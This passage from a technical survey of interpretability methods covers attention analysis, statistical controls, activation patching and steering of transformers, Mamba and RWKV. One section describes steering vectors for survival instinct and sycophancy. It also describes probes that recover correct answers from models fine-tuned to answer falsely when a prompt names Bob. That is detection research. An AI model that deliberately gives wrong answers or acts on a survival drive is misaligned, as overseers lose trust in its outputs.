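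Both designs change how an analyst should read an attention pattern. A row with 0.9 on a content word suggests that the head is active in an ordinary model, but in a gated model a closed gate may be suppressing the head's output. The analyst therefore needs to record the gate's value along with the pattern.

### Weight is not influence

The pattern gives only one of the two factors that determine what a head takes from a token. The other is the value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on a token whose transformed value has length 0.05, and 0.2 on a token whose transformed value has length 2. The vectors it adds have lengths

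$$0.8\times0.05 = 0.04 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2\times2 = 0.4,$$

so the token with a quarter of the attention contributes ten times as much.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, propose measuring this product for every pair of tokens. Leaving out offsets, norm-weighted attention is

$$\lVert A_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j\rVert = A_{ij}\,\lVert W_OW_V\,x_j\rVert .$$

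It takes little extra work, since $W_OW_V$ is the OV matrix, and rotating the residual stream doesn't change the result.

On BERT, the measure showed that [SEP], [CLS] (the marker at the start), commas and full stops contributed little despite their large attention weights. The rank correlation between attention weight and the length of the transformed vector was −0.69 for [SEP], where the two largely cancelled out, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Common words also contributed less than rare ones, mainly because their transformed vectors were shorter. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its transformed vector was 0.75, while its attention weight was almost unrelated to its frequency. These results support Clark and colleagues' view that attending to [SEP] does very little.

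Norm weighting treats longer vectors as more important, whatever their direction. Two tokens may contribute long vectors that point in opposite directions and cancel, yet both will rank high. A short vector may determine the model's output if later layers are sensitive to its direction. The measure also covers only one head at a time, and it treats $x_j$ as though it contained information only from token $j$. After several layers, the vector at "cat" also contains information from other words.

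### Attention rollout

Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to trace information back through the layers to the original tokens. It averages the patterns of all heads in layer $\ell$ to get $A_\ell$, mixes in the identity matrix for the residual connection, and multiplies the results:

$$R = \bar A_L\,\bar A_{L-1}\cdots\bar A_1, \qquad \bar A_\ell = \tfrac12(A_\ell+I).$$

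Row $i$ of $R$ gives each input token's share of the credit for the final vector at position $i$. The product sums over every path from an input token to that position, weighting each path by the attention along it.

The method makes several strong assumptions. It treats all heads as equally important and gives the residual connection half the weight in every layer. It also ignores the value vectors, assumes that MLP blocks leave the proportions unchanged, and can't represent cancellation because all entries are zero or positive.

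Rollout can be badly wrong when a text contains an attention sink. Suppose a text has two tokens, and in each of 12 layers the second puts 0.8 of its attention on the first and 0.2 on itself. Averaging the attention matrix with the identity makes the second token's row $(0.4, 0.6)$. After 12 layers the second token keeps $0.6^{12}$, or about 0.2%, of the credit, so rollout assigns 99.8% to the first token, even if that token is a sink that contributed almost nothing because its value vector is near zero.

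Barbero and colleagues derive a similar sum over paths, but as an upper limit on how strongly a change in one token can affect another, ignoring changes to the attention pattern. Under that assumption, little attention along every path rules out a strong effect, but a lot of attention doesn't guarantee one. Using norm-weighted attention in the product and measuring the residual connection's share, instead of fixing it at half, would avoid the error in the example but not the problems with MLP blocks and cancellation.

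### Does attention explain a prediction?

The best-known dispute about attention began with recurrent networks rather than transformers. Many of these networks had an attention layer near the output, and researchers often presented its weights as showing which words mattered most. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on a range of language tasks. The weights often had no correlation with gradient-based measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace could also find very different attention weights that gave the same prediction. They argued that a model's attention to certain words doesn't explain its answer if it would have given the same answer while attending to other words.

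Such alternatives can exist because two positions may hold nearly the same value vector, in which case moving all the attention from one to the other barely changes the output. In a recurrent network, neighbouring positions share a lot of information because each position's vector summarises the text around it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what one means by an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. They proposed four tests:

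- Replace the learned weights with equal ones. If the model does just as well, the task doesn't need attention and can't settle the question.
- Train the same model from several random seeds, to see how much attention varies anyway.
- Freeze the attention weights of a trained model and impose them on a simpler one, to see whether they help it with the task.
- Train a complete model to attend differently while making the same predictions, instead of altering the weights one input at a time.

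Models with different attention and similar predictions existed, but their attention weights did poorly on the frozen-weights test, so the ordinary weights contained information about the task that the alternatives lacked. This shows that Jain and Wallace had not proved attention useless, but it doesn't show that the most attended word caused a prediction.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that researchers had little reason to use attention to rank input words by their influence on an answer, because input saliency methods exist for that purpose.

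Jain and Wallace's warning applies even more strongly to today's transformers. A prediction depends on hundreds or thousands of heads, MLP blocks change the vectors between attention layers, and much of the attention goes to sinks, so an attention map is poor evidence that a particular word caused an answer. But a pattern can still describe what one head does, and analysts can test that narrower claim. Researchers studying induction heads did this by replacing a head's pattern with the one its description predicts. Jain and Wallace's alternative patterns don't count against such a result, because it concerns how the head normally works, not whether another pattern could have produced the same answer.

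### Sparse attention, linear attention and Mamba

In sparse attention, each position attends to only some of the earlier ones. A fixed rule or a learned selection step picks these positions, and a softmax then divides the attention among them. The analyst can inspect both the selection and the weights. A weight of zero may mean only that the position was not selected. The baseline for entropy also changes from the length of the text to the number of selected positions.

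Linear attention leaves only its running summary to inspect directly. In the version that Rizwan and colleagues trained, this is a matrix $S_t$ that changes with each token:

$$S_t = \mathrm{Diag}(a_t)\,S_{t-1} + k_tv_t^\top, \qquad o_t = (S_t^\top q_t)\odot g_t ,$$

where $a_t$ sets how fast the old contents fade and $g_t$ is a gate. Substituting the first equation into itself until only the inputs remain gives

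$$o_t = g_t\odot\sum_{s\le t} M_{ts}\,v_s, \qquad M_{ts} = q_t^\top\,\mathrm{Diag}(a_t\odot a_{t-1}\odot\cdots\odot a_{s+1})\,k_s .$$

The output is again a weighted sum of value vectors, so $M$ is an implicit attention matrix. If every query and key is 1 and the contents halve at each step, the third row is $(0.25, 0.5, 1)$. Rows don't have to sum to 1 and entries can be negative, so entropy isn't defined for $M$ as it stands. The other scores require dividing each entry's absolute value by the sum of absolute values in its row. Norm weighting doesn't need this adjustment, provided it includes the gate.

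According to Rizwan and colleagues, Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses a form of linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers and gated softmax attention in the other 24. The linear layers can also overwrite old contents of the summary. Overwriting replaces the simple fading factor with a product of full matrices, but the output is still a weighted sum of values.

Mamba, a family of models without attention, allows the same derivation. For each channel, a Mamba layer updates a small state $h_t$ from the input $x_t$ and reads the output from it:

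$$h_t = A_th_{t-1}+B_tx_t,\quad y_t = C_th_t \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad y_t = \sum_{s\le t}\big(C_tA_t\cdots A_{s+1}B_s\big)\,x_s .$$

Here $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the input, as an attention pattern does, and the expression in brackets is the implicit attention from position $t$ to position $s$. In the original Mamba design, every channel has its own such matrix, so one layer can have thousands of them. Averaging them makes a readable plot but may cancel positive entries against negative ones. The layer also blends each token with a few earlier ones before this step, so a large entry at position $s$ may come from one of those earlier tokens. Mamba never computes these matrices when it runs, but an analyst can build them from recorded values of $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$, change an entry, and feed the resulting output to the rest of the model to see whether that entry matters.

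## Testing whether a pattern is real and used

Whether a pattern is real and whether the model uses it are separate questions that need separate tests. If changing one entry of an attention matrix changes the model's output, the model uses that entry. But a pattern that an analyst sees in the matrix can still come from chance or from the method, as when PCA produces oscillations that aren't in the data. A model also doesn't necessarily use a real pattern. GPT-2, for example, has real circles for the weekdays but can't do weekday arithmetic. And an analyst can change a model's answer by pushing its activations along a direction that the model doesn't normally use.

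### Many comparisons

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations, because the researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem and others that are harder to fix.

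Suppose an analyst tests 10,000 neurons for a link with some property, using a test that gives a false positive 1 time in 1,000. Even if no neuron has any link with the property, about 10 will pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, so a 5% risk of any false hit requires each neuron to pass at 0.05/10,000, or 5 in a million. This can discard weak but real links. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead limits the expected share of false hits among the reported ones. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and keeps the first $k$, for the largest $k$ with

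$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q ,$$

where $q$ is the share the analyst will tolerate. If 200 of the 10,000 neurons pass at 1 in 1,000, about 10 of them are probably false, which is 5%. If only 12 pass, most of them are probably false.

The count of comparisons has to include those the analyst doesn't report. Someone who looks at 50 principal components at each of four token positions in each of five layers has made 1,000 comparisons, even if the paper shows only one plot.

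Méloux and colleagues ran an analogue of the dead salmon study on a BERT model with random weights. They gave it 300 film-review sentences, averaged the activations over each sentence, and correlated every principal component in every layer with whether the review was positive. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level. The researchers deliberately didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and they don't expect these correlations to survive a correction. But a linear probe on the same activations also did better than chance, and the missing correction doesn't explain that.

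### Held-out data

Choosing the best of many candidates inflates its score. If 1,000 neurons have nothing to do with a yes-or-no label, each will classify about 50 of 100 sentences correctly, with a standard deviation of 5. The best of the 1,000 will get about 66 right. On 100 new sentences it will drop back to about 50. The new sentences should also come from a different source, because in the illusion found in BERT, the sentences that most activated a neuron had a different theme in each dataset.

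*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes single weights with rules that predict where in a text each weight fires. On new text, the rules lost more of their score in ordinary dense models than in models trained to have few nonzero weights. More of the rules for dense models had scored near 0.5, the most that a random rule can be expected to reach.

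A language model that judges the descriptions may also score them too high. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) uses a judge to decide whether the labels of autoencoder features point to a quirk that researchers trained into a model. The paper also applies each judge to models trained to have a different quirk, to measure how high the judge scores irrelevant labels. Only scores above this noise floor count as evidence.

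### Shuffled labels and random models

A linear probe with 4,096 inputs can almost always fit 700 sentences perfectly, whatever their labels. Retraining the probe on shuffled labels shows this, because it fits them just as well. On held-out sentences, the probe trained on shuffled labels should fall to chance accuracy, while the one trained on the real labels should stay above chance.

But a probe on a model with random weights can pass this test, because the model's activations still depend on the words. A review containing "awful" gets a different vector from one containing "great". To find out what training added, the analyst needs a control that changes the model.

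| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The method would fit any labels |
| Random weights throughout | The pattern comes from the text and the architecture |
| Random blocks, trained embeddings | The embeddings already contained the pattern |
| Random rotation of the residual stream | The pattern doesn't depend on the stream's axes |
| Partly trained model | The pattern appears early in training |

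Méloux and colleagues turn such comparisons into a p-value. The analyst runs the whole method on $B$ random versions and counts how many score at least as high as the real model:

$$\hat p = \frac{1+\#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{real}}\}}{B+1}.$$

If 3 of 100 random models match the real one, $\hat p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. The smallest possible value with 100 models is about 0.01, which limits how many comparisons the analyst can correct for. At a 0.05 significance level, a Bonferroni correction for 12 layers needs at least 239 random models, and one for 10,000 neurons needs 199,999. The analyst can use fewer models by recording only the best neuron's score in each random model and comparing the real model's neurons with those best scores. This gives each random model as many chances as the real one to produce a high score by luck.

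Méloux and colleagues ran the test on three probing tasks, each with 100 random models. For sentiment, probes on BERT did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish BERT from its random versions at any layer. For parts of speech, it could distinguish them only at the middle layers. The third task was to predict the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160M. Here the random models kept the trained embeddings and had random later blocks. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and the outputs of the random blocks explained about 38%. The outputs of the trained blocks explained slightly more than those of the random blocks, and by the last layers the gap was about 25 times the spread among the random models. The later layers therefore add something, but most of the information about location was already in the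 embeddings.

A layer can fail the test and still contain the information. Much of the information about parts of speech is in the tokens themselves, and layers with random weights pass it on.

Other methods separate trained and random models clearly. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in the raw coordinates of the residual stream. Its average detection score, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.80 for a trained Qwen model and 0.61 for a random one. The scores were 0.76 and 0.60 for Gemma, and 0.84 and 0.68 for Mistral. These gaps look too large to be luck, but the paper used only one random version of each model, so it can't measure how much random models vary, and the smallest possible p-value with $B=1$ is 0.5.

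Méloux and colleagues defend this statistical programme against the objection that the failures come from particular methods and better ones will remove them. They argue that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's capacity, were statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case. They exempt exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses. Several of their controls need very little computation, since shuffling labels or rotating recorded activations doesn't require training another model.

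### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the random-model control to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders on the residual stream of five versions of each:

- the trained model
- the model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
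- the same, but with the trained embeddings and unembeddings kept
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of a token received fresh random noise as its embedding

The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and Llama-3.1-70B wrote an explanation of each feature. The same model was then given passages with certain tokens marked and predicted, from the explanation alone, whether the marked tokens activated the feature. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above a wrongly marked one.

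In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control was near chance. The trained and random models were also much closer to each other in reconstruction quality than either was to the control. The gap in explanation scores between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest model, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

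The features found in trained and random models differ. One from a fully random model fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the company name "Stark Raving Solutions". Llama explained it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, which sounds like an abstract concept, but the feature responds to a single token. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in trained models but tended to stay low in random ones, where the features that did respond to many tokens usually had poor explanations.

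A random network can preserve such features because multiplying by a matrix doesn't destroy a sparse structure. If an activation is a sum of a few feature directions, $x = Dz$, then

$$Wx = (WD)z ,$$

which is a sum of the same few features along new directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy networks that random MLPs can make data look sparser than it was. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers. They don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from training, only that a high average explanation score doesn't prove it.

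Other researchers have mostly disputed how much the result implies. According to a forum answer in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others accepted the result but attributed it partly to how the explanations were produced. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, repeated the comparison on one layer of Pythia-1B. Autoencoders on the trained model did better on most tests that use labels, especially at finding single features that predict a given concept. Some of that gap comes from the models, since an ordinary probe on the residual stream also did better on the trained model (94%) than on the random one (84%). On automated explanations the trained model was only slightly ahead, which supports Heap and colleagues' narrower claim.

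In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized part of the autoencoder instead of the model. They either set the feature directions or the patterns that activate the features to random values and kept them fixed, or let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. On Gemma 2 2B, these baselines nearly matched ordinary autoencoders.

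| Test | With random parts | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated explanations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding concepts with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In the version with limited movement, directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. A direction that starts perpendicular to a real feature can still turn until its similarity with that feature is 0.6, so this baseline can learn a good deal. The two fully fixed versions are stricter baselines.

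A separate experiment used artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, so that what the autoencoders found could be checked directly. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the autoencoders explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

### Removing a component

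To test whether the model uses a pattern, the analyst has to change the activations, because none of these controls shows that. Ablation replaces a component's output $a(x)$ on input $x$ with something that doesn't depend on $x$. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the average output $\bar a$ over many inputs, and resampling ablation uses the output $a(x')$ on another input $x'$ chosen at random.

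Suppose plural and singular subjects are equally common, and a head writes 6 along some direction when the subject is plural and 4 when it is singular. Zero ablation sets the value to 0, which later layers have never received from this head, so the model may fail for reasons unrelated to grammatical number. Similarly, setting massive activations to zero ruins a model that works well when they are set to their average. Mean ablation sets the value to 5, which removes the information about number and keeps the constant part. Resampling gives 4 or 6, both of which occur naturally, but half the draws leave the value unchanged. The average effect is therefore about half that of always swapping one value for the other.

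The mean isn't always a natural value either. If the seven days of the week are represented as points on a circle, their average is the centre, which doesn't correspond to any day. The mean also depends on which inputs are averaged. An average over prompts that all mention a day of the week still carries the information that the word is a day, while an average over general text doesn't. Resampling avoids values that match no day, but it can create contradictions, such as one head's output representing Friday while the rest of the stream represents Monday.

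Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) warn in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods for finding the parts of a model responsible for a task.

### Activation patching step by step

In activation patching, researchers choose the replacement activation deliberately instead of at random. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the method with two landmarks.

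1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" (the clean prompt) and record the activation of one component, such as a head's output at the last token.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" (the corrupt prompt).
3. Run the corrupt prompt again, replacing the component's activation with the recorded one.
4. See how far the answer has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".

A common measure $m$ for the last step is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". The normalised recovery is

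$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}} .$$

If $m$ is 6 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupt one and 3 after patching, the recovery is 7/10, or 70%. A value of 0 means the patch left $m$ unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the clean difference. Values below 0 or above 1 are possible. The analyst should look at the two scores separately, because a patch can raise the recovery by lowering the score for "Rome" without raising the score for "Paris".

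High recovery doesn't show that the component computed the answer. Patching the entire residual stream at the last token after the last layer always gives a recovery of 1, because it already contains the answer that earlier components computed.

Patching can also work in the other direction, by putting the corrupt activation into the clean run, and the two directions can give different results. For example, suppose two components, $A$ and $B$, are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupt one, and an output $Y$ depends on them.

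| Rule for $Y$ | Put clean $A$ into the corrupt run | Put corrupt $A$ into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if either is 1 | Changes from 0 to 1 | Stays at 1 |
| 1 only if both are 1 | Stays at 0 | Changes from 1 to 0 |

Under the first rule, an analyst who only corrupts the clean run would wrongly conclude that $A$ doesn't matter. Under the second, restoring $A$ alone would lead to the same mistake.

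### Several explanations that fit equally well

Méloux and colleagues use the first rule to show that removing everything outside a proposed circuit may not settle whether the circuit is correct. The output stays the same on every input whether we keep only $A$ and set $B$ to zero, keep only $B$, or keep both. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves two equally good answers, because $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable.

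Setting one component at a time rules out both the circuit with only $A$ and the circuit with only $B$. On the corrupt prompt, setting $B$ to 1 changes the real output to 1, but the circuit with only $A$ predicts no change. Setting $A$ to 1 rules out the circuit with only $B$. Méloux and colleagues consider such ambiguity a deeper problem than random networks that look interpretable, because more data doesn't remove it. They recommend reporting all the explanations that fit, or adding interventions that distinguish them.

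Large models can also change their behaviour in response to an ablation. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath's group in which normally idle components became active when another component was removed. Suppose a head adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later head adds 2 only when the first is missing. Ablating the first head lowers the score by only 1, so the head seems a third as important as it is. Holding later components at their original values gives the direct effect of 3, and ablating both heads together also lowers the score by 3.

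### Waking a dormant direction

Patching a whole component can't say which part of its activation matters. Subspace patching copies only part of it. For a single direction $v$ of length 1, the patched activation is

$$h_{\text{corrupt}} + \big(v\cdot h_{\text{clean}} - v\cdot h_{\text{corrupt}}\big)\,v .$$

Makelov and colleagues show that this can change the answer in the expected way even when the model doesn't use $v$ to represent anything. Two coordinates are enough for an example. The first differs between the prompts, at 1 for clean and −1 for corrupt, but no later part of the model reads it. Later layers do read the second, but it is 0 on both prompts. Patching either coordinate alone has no effect on the output. Now let $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. The projections of the two activations on $v$ differ by $\sqrt2$, and the patched activation is

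$$(-1,0) + \sqrt2\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (0,1).$$

The patch sets the second coordinate to 1, a value it doesn't have on either prompt, and the output changes. It has activated this dormant coordinate through the difference in the unread one.

This can happen in MLP blocks because many directions in their neuron activations have no effect on the block's output. In Llama-3.1-8B, $W_{\text{down}}$ turns 14,336 neuron activations into 4,096 numbers, so it maps at least 10,240 perpendicular directions to zero. Distributed alignment search is trained to change the answer, so it can combine one of these directions with a dormant direction.

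Makelov and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Distributed alignment search found a direction in one MLP block that seemed to encode the names' positions, although earlier work had found the block contributes almost nothing to the task. They found the same effect with facts, where patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a small weight edit. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

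The example suggests two checks. The first is to compare the direction's effect with the effect of patching the whole component, because a direction that has more effect than its entire component is suspicious. In the example, patching the whole component gives $(1,0)$ and doesn't change the output. The second check is to remove the part of $v$ that $W_{\text{down}}$ maps to zero and patch again. In the example, this leaves only the dormant coordinate, and the effect disappears. Makelov and colleagues also describe a direction in the residual stream that encodes name position and held up in further experiments on the model's mechanism. They consider subspaces of the stream less prone to the illusion.

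In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed distributed alignment search, argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations most researchers would accept. They attributed the cases found in practice to the training and evaluation set-up.

The example can also be described using the directions $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Both coordinates then differ between the prompts and affect the output, but their effects cancel. In this description the model represents the feature twice, and the patch changes one copy. The algebra is consistent with both descriptions. Makelov and colleagues had considered the second and thought it unlikely, because nearly every MLP block between two components that pass on a feature would have to contain such a cancelling pair. Their argument is reasonable, but both sides can accept that a successful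 subspace patch needs support from other experiments.

### The task comes back

Nanda's group could replace neurons with formulas and check the result because modular addition problems have known correct answers. An analyst who finds a pattern in a new model may not know which behaviour it should affect, and average prediction error can miss effects on rare tokens. To use patching, the analyst must also write pairs of prompts that differ in the property of interest and little else.

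CircuitKIT, a library Seth and colleagues released in July 2026, is meant to reduce this work. It can use a template to turn a user's table of questions and answers into pairs of clean and corrupt prompts. It offers 13 methods for finding the components responsible for a behaviour. Its developers have tested six of them on GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, and the other seven only on one GPT-2 task. It reports several checks of the result instead of one score, because different types of ablation can give different results. CircuitKIT still relies on version 2 of TransformerLens, so it works on rewritten versions of models.

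The methods differ mainly in how much computation they need. ACDC tests each connection between components by removing it and running a forward pass. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, using the kind of gradient-based attribution that Arora and colleagues used for neurons, but its estimates can be inaccurate. For example, if the output is $a^2$, and $a$ is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupt one, the true effect is 9, but the gradient at the clean value is 6, so the estimate is $3\times6=18$. CircuitKIT's default method averages the gradient over points between the two values, which brings the estimate close to 9 if it uses enough points.

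Two of the 13 methods, IBCircuit and CD-T, need only clean prompts, not prompt pairs. Both still need a task, since IBCircuit looks for a small set of components that preserves performance on that task, and CD-T traces the sources of a particular prediction.

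## What carries over from one model to another

An analyst who takes a tool from one model to another may be relying on its code, its procedure, an object fitted with it, or a finding made with it. With a tuned lens, for example:

- The code carries over if the program that trains the lens runs on the new model and records the right activations. Libraries such as nnterp make this easier.
- The procedure carries over if a lens trained on the new model predicts its output well from intermediate layers.
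- The fitted object, here the trained matrices, carries over if it works on the new model without retraining.
- The finding carries over if what the lens showed in the old model, such as predictions that move steadily towards the final answer, is also true of the new one.

Objects fitted to one model, such as probes and lenses, carry over to another least often. Rotating a model's residual stream and adjusting its weights to match leaves its output unchanged, so two separately trained models need not store a concept along the same direction. A probe from one model is therefore likely to be useless on another of the same width, and it can't be applied at all if the widths differ. Models with a common origin are an exception. For example, a lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked on Vicuna. A finding can also hold across models whose directions differ, as with the assistant axis, which was found in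 three models.

| Tool | Access needed | What to refit for a new model | Needs attention or an MLP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Activations | The components | Neither |
| Fourier analysis | Weights or activations for ordered inputs | The spectrum and key frequencies | Neither |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | One autoencoder per layer | Neither |
| Logit lens | Residual stream, final normalisation, unembedding | Nothing | Neither |
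| Tuned lens | The same | A matrix and a vector per layer | Neither |
| J-lens | The same, and gradients | A matrix per layer | Neither |
| Patchscopes | Reading and changing activations | Nothing, though the prompt may need rewording | Neither |
| Natural language autoencoder | Reading and changing activations | Two language models | Neither |
| QK and OV matrices | Weights | The products | Attention |
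| Singular value decomposition | Weights | The factors | Neither |
| Parameter decomposition | Weights, activations and gradients | The pieces | Neither |
| Inspection of neurons | Neuron activations | Examples and descriptions for every neuron | An MLP |
| Inspection of attention patterns | Values inside the attention block | The scores for each head | Attention, or a layer that allows an implicit pattern |
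| Linear probe | Activations and labels | The probe | Neither |
| Ablation and activation patching | Changing activations | Averages, prompt pairs and the list of components | Neither |

Even a tool that doesn't need refitting needs to be checked on each model. The logit lens can be run on any language model with a residual stream, but it gave no interpretable predictions in most layers of GPT-Neo.

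### A direct test on Mamba and RWKV

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tests three interpretability methods developed for transformers on Mamba and RWKV. These recurrent language models carry information forward in a fixed-size state instead of attending to earlier tokens, but they have a residual stream, which is all the three methods need.

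The first method was steering. For each behaviour and each layer, the researchers computed a difference in means:

$$v_\ell = \mathbb E[h_\ell \mid \text{answer shows the behaviour}] - \mathbb E[h_\ell \mid \text{answer doesn't show it}].$$

The steering vectors $v_\ell$ came from activations at the answer letter of two-choice questions about seven behaviours, including survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. A multiple of the vector, usually between −3 and 3, was then added to the residual stream. The closest comparison is between a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and BTLM, a transformer with 3 billion, because both were trained on the same text. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and had little effect on sycophancy in either. A 7-billion-parameter RWKV model also responded less than Llama 2 for some behaviours, but more consistently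 across layers. These figures are the best over all layers, which favours models with more layers.

Paulo and colleagues also computed a steering vector for the recurrent state, using the same subtraction. Ordinary steering adds its vector at every generated token, but the state carries a change forward, so adding the vector once, at the last token of the prompt, was enough. When they subtracted the state for "Write in English" from the state for "Use French" and added half the difference, RWKV responded in French to an English request for a story about dogs. Steering the state and the stream together worked slightly better than steering either alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Paulo and colleagues suggest that steering the stream already changes the state, since each layer computes its state from the stream.

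The tuned lens worked much as it does in transformers. It predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. In the earliest layers of Mamba it mostly returned the input token, because these Mamba models use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. GPT-2 also uses one matrix for both, so this difference isn't due to recurrence.

For the third test, the researchers fine-tuned 11 versions of Mamba and 11 of BTLM, each on a different yes-or-no task. Each version learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and incorrectly when it mentioned Bob. The researchers then trained linear probes on easy questions with Alice and tested whether the probes could find the correct answer to hard questions with Bob. Random guessing would score 0.5.

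| Probe | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels | 0.71 | 0.70 |

(The paper's summary gives 0.52 for the transformer in the third row, but its results for the separate tasks average 0.71.)

Probes could therefore recover the correct answer from both models while the models gave the wrong one. The averages combine very different results across tasks. In Mamba, the difference in means scored 0.98 on sentiment and 0.49 on modular addition. But on hard modular addition questions, Mamba's own answers scored only 0.59 even with Alice in the prompt, so the model had little knowledge for a probe to find. A related method, which uses the probes' outputs to flag Bob's prompts as unusual, worked slightly less well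 on Mamba than on the transformer.

Paulo and colleagues did not test methods for finding circuits, and they excluded StripedHyena, a hybrid model, because some of its blocks use attention.

### State-space, hybrid and mixture-of-experts models

Tools that examine neurons or heads need something else to examine in Mamba, a state-space model. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) start from Mamba's implicit attention matrices. They average these over heads, derive a weight for each token, and use these weights to sum a layer's hidden states into one vector. They then look for the parts of this vector that vary most as the input changes how strongly the state updates, and ablate them to see which matter. Multiplying the chosen parts by 2 or 5 improved results by an average of 8.27% across seven state-space models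 and six benchmarks.

Mohan and colleagues conclude that a small number of subspaces form a bottleneck. But in the 130-million-parameter Mamba model, their procedure selected 668 of 768 subspaces, or 87%. An intervention that amplifies most of a layer may work because the layer's output as a whole is too weak. Amplifying all 768 equally would test this.

They also report that disturbing these subspaces raised Mamba's perplexity on factual prompts by 394.1%, while a transformer's stayed comparatively stable. That figure matches the result for one of the nine kinds of fact they tested, which network first broadcast a programme. Across the nine, Mamba's increases ranged from 46% for continents to 475% for capitals. The transformer's perplexity fell for seven of the nine, so the intervention may not have removed comparable information from the two models.

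The name "sparse autoencoder" can be misleading. Most sparse autoencoders expand an activation into thousands of features, but the one in this study compresses 768 coordinates into 230. Its outputs are closer to a low-dimensional summary than to a dictionary of separate concepts.

An analyst may need two procedures to study attention patterns in a hybrid model. Kimi K3, for example, has ordinary attention patterns in some layers and only implicit ones in the rest. Tools that read the residual stream don't depend on which kind of layer wrote to it.

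Goodfire's study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B showed that neuron inspection can work on a mixture-of-experts model, but comparing neurons between such models requires care. Recording zeros for the tokens that the router sends to other experts creates false similarity. Suppose two neurons are in experts that receive the same share $p$ of tokens. On those tokens their activations are independent, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. With zeros everywhere else, their correlation is

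$$\frac{(1-p)\mu^2}{\sigma^2+(1-p)\mu^2}.$$

If $p$ is 1/32 and $\mu$ equals $\sigma$, the correlation is 0.49, even though the neurons share only the routing. Computing the correlation only on tokens that reach both neurons avoids this error.

### Images instead of words

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) adapts an attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation to language and vision models built on Mamba. The method starts with the model's output score and divides it among the inputs, layer by layer, and the total should stay the same at every step. The basic version multiplies each input by the gradient of the output with respect to it, which conserves the total in a linear layer without offsets.

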